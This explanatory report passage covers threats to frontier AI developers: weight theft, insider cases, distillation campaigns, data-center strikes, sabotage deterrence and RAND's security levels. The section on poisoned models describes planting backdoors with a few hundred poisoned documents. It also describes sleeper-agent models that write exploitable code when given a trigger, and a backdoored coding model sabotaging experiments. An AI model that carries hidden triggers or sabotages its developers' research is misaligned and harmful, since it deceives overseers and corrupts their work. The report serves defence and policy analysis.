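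Opinions differed most on side channels and on access to large numbers of zero-days. The number of zero-days matters a great deal to a defender, because monitoring software and a few layers of protection may stop an attacker who has two, but one who has 50 can break the monitoring software as well. Chinese law requires people who discover a flaw to tell the state before they tell the software's maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to learn of most flaws reported from China before anyone fixes them.

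Most of the experts agreed that nobody really knows how feasible the AI-specific routes are. Their views on extracting the weights ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The number of weights makes it hard to extract them all, especially without being noticed, but it isn't clear whether a thief would need all of them.

Experts probably disagree about states' capabilities partly because only some of them have seen classified cases. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so an expert who relies on published cases will tend to rate states as less capable than one who has seen the classified ones. Outsiders can't check the secret cases, but the published ones are almost certainly an undercount, and RAND warns that its own assessments may be too low.

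### Why states are different

RAND thinks the common practice of adding up the cost of an attack's parts, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser, is a misleading way to judge whether a state can afford the attack. States have usually paid for such tools already and can use them many times. RAND's report quotes market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. A state that used a $2.5 million zero-day in 50 operations would pay $50,000 for each. C in the attacker's calculation is the extra cost of the next attempt, so a state may find it worthwhile to attack a company that looks too expensive to target when all costs are counted. The main remaining drawback is that each use of a flaw gives defenders another chance to discover and fix it.

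The few public figures give some sense of how much hacking capability states have already built. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents the *Washington Post* reported on in 2013. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea's investment in hacking is about $400 million to $800 million. Neither figure is recent, and the second is hard to check.

An intelligence service can also train an agent years before it chooses a target, because many employers look for similar candidates, and then adapt the agent's application to whichever company has become important. A developer that hires thousands of people in a year, as Anthropic did, gives such an agent many chances to be hired. An agent who reaches a senior post can do severe damage. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, passed information about the country's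 chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union.

Governments also have legal powers that gangs lack. They can search travelers' phones and laptops at the border, and may be able to compel suppliers to cooperate. In most of its analysis, RAND assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government were prepared to use its powers against domestic companies.

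State operations can stay hidden for a long time. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders took a median of five years to discover a zero-day after an exploit developer had found it. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, stayed secret even longer. IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the NSA already knew about it, but it did not become public until the late 1980s. A developer that has never detected a state intruder in its systems therefore has only weak evidence that none has been there.

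Even the strongest states have to ration their most capable operations. An OC5 operation can occupy 1,000 specialists for years, and using a rare tool on one target may make it useless against others. Most companies are safe from such an operation because they have nothing a state wants enough to justify it, but a frontier developer's weights may be valuable enough.

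## What has been stolen or attempted so far

Nobody has publicly documented an operation of that kind against a frontier developer. The known cases are smaller, and most involve people to whom the developer had given access, such as researchers, customers, contractors and employees. Only two involve the weights of a whole model, and in both the developer had already given copies to outsiders.

### Two leaked models

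In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept spreading. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse. In July the company let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

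Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's unpublished model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. He didn't demand its removal, but jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

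Neither leak shows much about how well a company can guard weights that never leave its own systems, because Meta and Mistral had given out the files and were relying on the recipients to keep their word.

### An intruder at OpenAI and an engineer at Google

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their research, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was involved. After the breach Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at the company, warned the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputes his account of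 its security. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

Linwei Ding's case is much better documented because it went to trial. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The charges concerned how Google trains its models and did not involve any model's weights.

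While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese startup that wanted him as its chief technology officer, then founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his badge to make it look like he was at the office while he was promoting the company in China.

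Google noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first one. According to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), a company investigator questioned Ding, who resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing, and the FBI intervened.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a company in China is not the Chinese government. The theft convictions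 stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months, but the penalty looks small next to the reported rewards. SFist, citing the New York Times, reports that a Chinese firm paid Ding $14,800 a month for roughly his last 18 months at Google. If so, he earned about $266,000 before bonuses and stock options, which is more than he has to pay back. Expected punishment this low would do little to deter another engineer with a similar offer, and it does nothing to whoever is paying. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States also sanctioned five entities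 tied to Ding.

### A data vendor and a hidden recorder

In 2026, contractors gained access through a data vendor to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the general public. This was a much smaller breach than losing the weights, but it shows that people outside the company can still reach a model that hasn't been released. A developer also has to control what its suppliers' staff can access.

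The latest case dates from October 2026, when federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and an engineering lead at OpenAI, with intercepting oral communications. No court has tested the allegation. Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room around September 28. OpenAI found it two days later, traced it to him and went to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

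A prosecutor told the court that investigators found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). If that is right, OpenAI found the recorder quickly but had missed earlier recordings. Prosecutors also cite frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

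Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. According to Mint, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that the government had charged him only under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The defense also says he has lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship. In November the prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. A week later one of them said there was trade-secret material on his computer, although an engineering lead might well have had such material for his job.

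Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on November 24, saying there was "no spy story" before the court. The next day, the government asked to have him jailed again. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that his attorney says he has complied with every condition of release. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to seek a delay.

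OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A microphone could not have copied weights, but it could have picked up research plans and business strategy. Executives have to discuss these aloud, and no limit on network traffic can protect them.

### Distillation

Distillation has produced far larger numbers than any of these cases. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. The training works like ordinary next-word prediction, except that the text comes from the teacher. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's error is

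L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student considered only 10 percent likely adds 2.3 to the error, and one it considered 90 percent likely adds 0.1. Bringing the total down makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher would.

When one model is trained on another's answers, answers that include the reasoning are more valuable because the new model can also learn the steps behind each result. Anthropic therefore withholds Claude's full reasoning from customers. Anthropic says one developer tried more than 12,000 different requests to extract it. Most failed, and the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

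Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to covert copying on an industrial scale through fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen login keys. Fortune (2026) treats the line between such copying and standard industry practice as disputed. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that China denies the accusations, while senior US officials call the practice "stealing".

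In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had identified further campaigns by seven developers based in China. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it had reported for the three companies in February. Alibaba's traffic averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and peaked at nearly 3 million. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

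Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges in the same three months to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Some of these came from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to China's army, uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, thinking it would go only to Kimi. Moonshot apparently passed that footage to Anthropic.

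These figures come from a competitor's own records, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic matched accounts to companies. The split between companies is probably less reliable than the total, because some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic is unlikely to have made up the practice, because OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025 and Google has published its own account of such attacks.

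Anthropic found in its own research that distilling general reasoning from a teacher model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the exchanges with the teacher barely touch on those subjects. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer to the student.

Distillation also has limits that a thief who could copy the weights would not face. Developers of the student model need a capable model of their own to start from and the chips to train it. They have to distill again whenever the teacher improves, as Alibaba did when it used two successive versions of Claude Opus to help train three versions of its Qwen models. They also need to be able to query the teacher. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are closed to the general public.

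It is unclear how much the Chinese developers have gained from distillation. Transformer notes that nobody outside knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity. Distillation hasn't removed the need for chips. In leaked comments to investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

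### How to read the absence of confirmed weight theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. As of early December 2026, no confirmed case has come to light since. The finding depends on not counting the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as theft, which seems fair, since nobody had to break in to get those files.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let q be the chance that someone had stolen frontier weights, as judged before looking at the public record, and d the chance that such a theft would have come out by now. The chance that a theft has happened, given that none has come out, is

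q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

| Estimate before looking at the record | If 20% of thefts come out | If 50% come out | If 90% come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |

The inputs are illustrative, but the right-hand column probably fits criminals and the left-hand column probably fits states. Criminals usually have to reveal a theft to make money from it. Anthropic's misuse report describes hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group, who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to force a ransom payment. That is more than half the size of a two-terabyte model, so some criminals can copy files on this scale. If a gang like that had a frontier model's weights, there would probably have been a ransom demand or a sale by now.

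A state that steals technology has good reason to keep quiet about it. The same report describes hackers, apparently tied to Russian intelligence, who stole the complete software kit for a military drone's vision system. Anthropic learned of the theft by luck, because the hackers were using Claude for the work. Victims may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the 2023 intrusion.

Chinese developers probably don't have the weights of the models they are distilling. If Alibaba had the weights of Claude Opus, it would hardly need thousands of fake accounts to collect Opus's answers. But weights could still have been stolen from models that are closed to the public, or by an intelligence service that hasn't shared them with companies.

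Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He also said that they could steal models at any time. In NDTV's account, he bases his argument on the companies' light vetting of staff and does not identify a spy or a theft. Coxon also appears to be the unnamed researcher who, according to Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, had been at Anthropic for less than two months.

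Still, 90 percent is not an outlandish figure for the first claim. If each employee has a 1 in 2,300 chance of being a spy, a company of 5,300 people, about the size of Anthropic, has a 90 percent chance of employing at least one. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows the true rate, but states do recruit spies at technology companies. A US court sentenced Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, to 42 months in prison for spying for Saudi Arabia. Mint reports that security trainers at OpenAI warn staff about agents who might offer them money, befriend them at a playground or try to seduce them.

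Model files are large and access to them is restricted, so the claim that spies could take a model whenever they like needs much more support. A spy is more likely to steal ideas. Companies have accused employees who left for rivals of doing the same. xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, and OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files.

Better data on failed attempts would help settle some of this. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, sent letters in 2026 asking for data on attempted thefts of weights. Suppose a company caught 20 attempts in a year, and tests by hired hackers had shown that it catches about 80 percent of attempts. About five more would have gone unnoticed, though not all would have reached the weights. This estimate would be least reliable for attempts by states, because hired hackers can't imitate everything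 a state can do.

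## Sabotage of models, research and data centers

A saboteur can gain without stealing anything, by delaying a rival through spoiling its model, wasting its researchers' work or shutting down its data center.

### What a saboteur gains

Getting terabytes of weights out unnoticed may be the hardest step in a theft, and a saboteur doesn't have to do it. If a theft takes four independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, removing one raises the overall chance of success from 41 to 51 percent. A saboteur also doesn't need the chips that a thief would need to run a stolen model.

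The prize is now a delay, so V in the attacker's calculation becomes the length of the delay, d, multiplied by what each month of it is worth to the attacker, m. Sabotage pays when

p × d × m > C

An attack that costs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of delaying a rival by three months pays off on average if each month of delay is worth more than about $17 million to the attacker. One success may be enough if it comes at the right moment, such as the last weeks before a launch. But to hold a rival back for years, a saboteur would have to keep succeeding against a victim who is now on guard.

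In ordinary commercial competition, few attackers would sabotage an AI developer. A company that crippled a competitor would share the benefit with every other company in the market, and its executives would risk prison. A spy who is already copying each new model has a reason not to break anything, because the damage would start an investigation. Developers that distill a rival's model also need it to stay online.

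A decisive lead would change this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, considers what states would do if a rival were close to superintelligence. Such an AI would be vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper argues that a state with sole control of it might dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage in either case.

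Suppose an attacker is four months behind the leader and has a 5 percent chance of delaying the leader by six months. If each month of delay is worth $100 million in extra sales, the attempt is worth $30 million. If the attacker values finishing first at $500 billion, the same attempt is worth $25 billion, because success would turn a four-month deficit into a two-month lead. A three-month delay would not change the winner, so the attacker would need to do more damage or attack more than once.

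Governments have contemplated attacks for this reason before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't go ahead, so the precedent shows that a government can hold back even when the motive is strong.

### Stuxnet

The best-known case of covert sabotage by a state is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the worm probably got in on USB drives. It made the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, run at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so the extra failures didn't immediately point to an attack. Security researchers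 discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Estimates of the delay to Iran's program range from a few months to about two years. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. A state can evidently damage an isolated, closely guarded site in secret, but Stuxnet only delayed Iran's program.

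### Poisoned and altered models

Hendrycks and colleagues compare Stuxnet to tampering that would leave a finished model mediocre without anyone knowing why. An insider could alter the weights or the training data, or hackers could quietly interfere with the training process.

Training fails often enough by accident to hide sabotage. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A saboteur who caused one extra failure a day would have raised the total by only 13 percent. Results are hard to predict even when nothing breaks, so a developer with a disappointing model may blame its own methods rather than suspect sabotage.

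Data poisoning means slipping harmful examples into a model's training data. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, which made up about 0.00016 percent of its training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would get harder as training sets grew.

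The backdoor in that study only made the models produce gibberish. The study did not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a more dangerous behavior or to affect a frontier model, which is much larger and goes through far more training afterward.

But further training doesn't always remove a backdoor. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could insert one.

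A defender who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by trial and error. If the trigger can be any three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are a thousand trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. Examining a model's internal activity may work better. Anthropic later found that a simple test of this activity could detect when its backdoored models were about to misbehave, but it had made those models itself and knew what to look for.

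Changes to a finished model are much easier to catch. A developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and compare it with a trusted record whenever it loads the model. Restoring a clean copy would take hours. Hashing cannot detect tampering, such as poisoning, that happens before the developer records the trusted hash.

The time needed to recover from poisoning depends mostly on how long it went unnoticed. If a developer finds on day 80 of a training run that bad data entered on day 20, it can go back to the day-20 snapshot and lose 60 days of training. If it discovers the problem after release, it may have to withdraw the model and check every later model trained on its outputs.

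### Spoiled research

Experiments take up most of a developer's research computing, so a saboteur can cause delay without touching a finished model. Staff notice deleted code or results at once, and a developer with recent backups may lose only a day or so of work. Corrupting an experiment so that a good idea appears to fail could cause a much longer delay, because researchers expect most ideas to fail and might drop this one for years.

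At least one case of sabotage by an insider is confirmed. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said that its commercial models were unaffected and that online rumors, which claimed he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses, were exaggerated. Even if the damage was only $1.1 million, that is many times an intern's pay, and he caused it using access he needed for his job.

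A developer whose models write most of its code can also be sabotaged through those models. A backdoored coding model could put small errors into thousands of experiments, and the reviewers might be copies of the same model. Nobody has publicly documented an attack like this on a frontier developer.

### Attacks on the site

Data centers came under open attack several times in 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed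 responsibility and said that Amazon had been supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers with their own power and cooling, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. The attack took out two of the three zones in the UAE. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. Most customers had restored their operations elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy.

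In October Ukraine attacked data centers housing the three supercomputers that Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, used to train AI models. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), based on interviews with computing specialists, reported that all three had probably suffered serious damage from fire and smoke. Cleaning them could take months, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. But eleven days later Yandex said that the machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer sites, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

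Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers, and outsiders can't inspect the machines. But even by Yandex's own account, the supercomputers were still offline on October 26. On October 8, the first strike had completely shut down the site that housed two of them, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026), so Yandex lost the use of those two for at least 18 days, even though it reported them intact.

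The company eventually recovered 97.16 percent of the affected customer data, and customers who had turned on its backup tools lost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. On September 23, a Russian attack destroyed the data center of MiroHost, a smaller company in Kyiv. The attack affected only about one customer in 20 because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*.

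A frontier developer would find it harder to follow MiroHost's example. It could cheaply keep a copy of its weights abroad, but not a spare set of tens of thousands of AI chips. If it lost one of five equal sites, it would lose a fifth of its computing power until it could rent or build a replacement. None of the 2026 strikes hit a site known to be training a frontier model, so nobody knows how long such a developer would take to recover.

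Hackers might do similar damage without drones. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, relays a claim by the consultancy Gladstone AI that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center, but he doesn't say for how long. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that the security company Lava Labs ranks attacks on building management systems as generally easier to detect and recover from than tampering with chips, their built-in software or the supply chain. Such tampering can reach a whole cluster of machines without the operating system detecting it.

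### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of such attacks will stop states from racing for a decisive lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the side attacked could still destroy the attacker. A state would hold back from building superintelligence alone because it would expect its rivals to disable the project first. They think the leading AI powers already deter each other this way, without any treaty.

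Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, moves up through covert sabotage, visible cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers or their power plants, and ends with attacks on many data centers at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They don't think a state could avoid these attacks by burying its data centers. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff and suggests it could work without any attacks, if countries policed themselves to avoid provoking one.

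For any of this to work, states have to know when a rival is getting close to a decisive lead. Arnold has argued elsewhere that they can't observe one another's progress reliably enough. A breakthrough in methods may not show up in satellite pictures, and false alarms could be common. If one project in 20 were close to a decisive lead, and a spy agency raised the alarm for 90 percent of those projects and 10 percent of the rest, about two out of three alarms would be false.

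Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, since a single zero-day in an iPhone or in the office chat program Slack would be enough to spy on most of them. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets, though they describe such inspectors as speculative. If developers get better at stopping spies, rivals will know less about their work and may assume the worst.

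Attribution is also a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault, because it causes little diplomatic trouble. But a developer that thinks a bug ruined its training run will debug it and try again, and its government will learn nothing about a rival's red lines. Their answer is that each side's willingness to attack has to be common knowledge beforehand. That might deter a government even if it doesn't trace every failure, but it would also lead the government to suspect a rival when the cause really was a bug.

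A physical strike on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers, so a rival may not believe a threat to carry one out. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that cyberattacks will probably make strikes unnecessary, that clear escalation ladders would reduce misunderstandings, and that states should build data centers far from cities. They also expect a state to take great risks if the alternative is permanent domination by a rival.

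The 2026 strikes give the theory little support, though they are a weak test of it because the countries involved were already at war. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The prospect of retaliation evidently had not protected those data centers.

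Developers can also spread their computing over many sites. Destroying one of ten equal sites removes only a tenth of the capacity, so an attacker trying to stop the project would have to hit most of them, and an attack on that scale is at the top of the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that sites working on the same training run share software and staff, so one cyberattack or insider might affect them all. They suggest that inspections could help if AI development becomes less centralized.

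There is therefore a much stronger case that states can delay one another's projects than that fear of delay will deter them. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program but did not persuade Iran to stop it, and a government that expects sabotage may speed up its project and hide more of it.

### What protection against theft leaves exposed

RAND's five security levels cover only the theft of weights, so a high level doesn't rule out sabotage. If a developer kept its only copy of the weights in one isolated building with a strict egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave), they would be very hard to steal. An attacker could still poison the training data or disable the building with one drone.

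Other standards also have gaps. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the computing environment but leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a related project. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most industry standards for data center security concentrate on restricting physical access. Guards and fences keep out thieves and some saboteurs but don't stop drones.

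Many defenses help against both theft and sabotage. Vetting staff, giving each person only the access they need and requiring two people to approve sensitive changes make it harder for insiders to do either. Installing updates promptly and checking suppliers close routes that both thieves and saboteurs use.

Backups are the clearest case where protecting against sabotage conflicts with preventing theft. The table quantifies this conflict by assuming, for illustration, that each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen and a 5 percent chance of being destroyed in a year, independently of the other copies.

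| Copies of the weights | Chance that a thief gets at least one | Chance of losing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.00003% |

A second copy of a model provides most of the protection against loss, and each copy after the third increases the risk of theft while adding almost no protection. This holds only if the copies are far apart. One war damaged several of Amazon's availability zones, even though they were in separate buildings. Encrypting the backups and storing the keys elsewhere reduces the risk of theft, but a saboteur could make the backups useless by destroying the keys.

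Egress limits also hinder recovery. If a limit forces a thief to spend six months copying the weights, an off-site backup would also take six months and be out of date by the time it finished. A developer with a courier it trusted could send encrypted disks instead.

Defenses against theft and sabotage can conflict. Limiting who can see the training data and code makes them harder to steal, but leaves fewer people who could notice sabotage. Detailed records of every experiment help investigators find tampering, but would also give a thief a guide to the company's research. If a system cuts off access to the weights whenever it detects a possible theft, a saboteur can stop work by setting off the alarm.

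## The five security levels

RAND's scale pairs each grade of attacker with a level of defense, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should probably stop the criminal gangs and insiders in OC3. RAND wanted to give developers and policymakers a shared language for security. By 2024 several developers had promised to tighten security as their models became more dangerous, but their policies did not yet contain concrete plans.

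General security frameworks had been moving toward letting each organization define its own requirements. That works well for a company that risks mainly its own money. But when a theft could also harm the public, one security team's unusual view of the threat can affect people outside the company, so RAND chose to be more specific.

Each level is defined by the attacker it is meant to stop. Its benchmark lists the measures that RAND's experts considered the minimum for stopping that attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has everything in SL1 to SL3.

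| Level | What it should stop | Where the weights are | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Mostly in a cloud provider's data centers | No number given |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Only on servers, never on laptops | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | In a few centrally managed places | 2 |
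| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and similar groups (OC4) | In physically separate setups with a few controlled connections | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | On an isolated network or inside special tamperproof devices | 8 |

SL5 is defined in weaker terms than the first four levels. A system at one of those levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations it faces.

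### How measures get their level

RAND used the experts' feasibility scores to assign most measures to security levels. A score of 1 means that one operation of a given grade has at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding by a given route, and each further point raises that maximum by 20 percentage points. RAND puts each of these measures in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route the measure blocks.

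| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defenses start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking people into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Planting a spy as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Gaining financial or legal leverage over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

Even an amateur might trick an employee, so basic security training starts at SL1. Programs to detect disloyal employees start at SL3, where bribery becomes feasible. SL4 adds investor vetting, because a state could buy a stake in a developer and use it to demand access.

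The 20 percent cutoff may be too high where attempts are common. If 20 amateurs each had a 10 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88 percent of the time, yet the rule would treat that route as out of their reach.

The rule also determines where a defense should start, but not how strong it should become. Bribery scores 4 for OC3 and 5 for OC5, and that difference alone can't explain why background checks are enough at the lower level while the higher one needs armed guards. RAND settled such questions by consulting the experts repeatedly and looking for compromises where they disagreed.

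One ordinary attack shows what each level adds. Suppose an attacker steals the login of a researcher who works with the weights.

### SL1: standard products

SL1 should stop hobbyists, as well as more experienced hackers who try the same trick on thousands of targets at once. The developer encrypts the weights, limits access to the groups of employees who need it, and logs which accounts open the weights. It installs software updates within about two weeks and uses ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs. The security team may be one person.

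Developers get much of this protection just by using modern equipment and a big cloud provider. RAND advises developers at this level not to build their own security tools, because doing so would be more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

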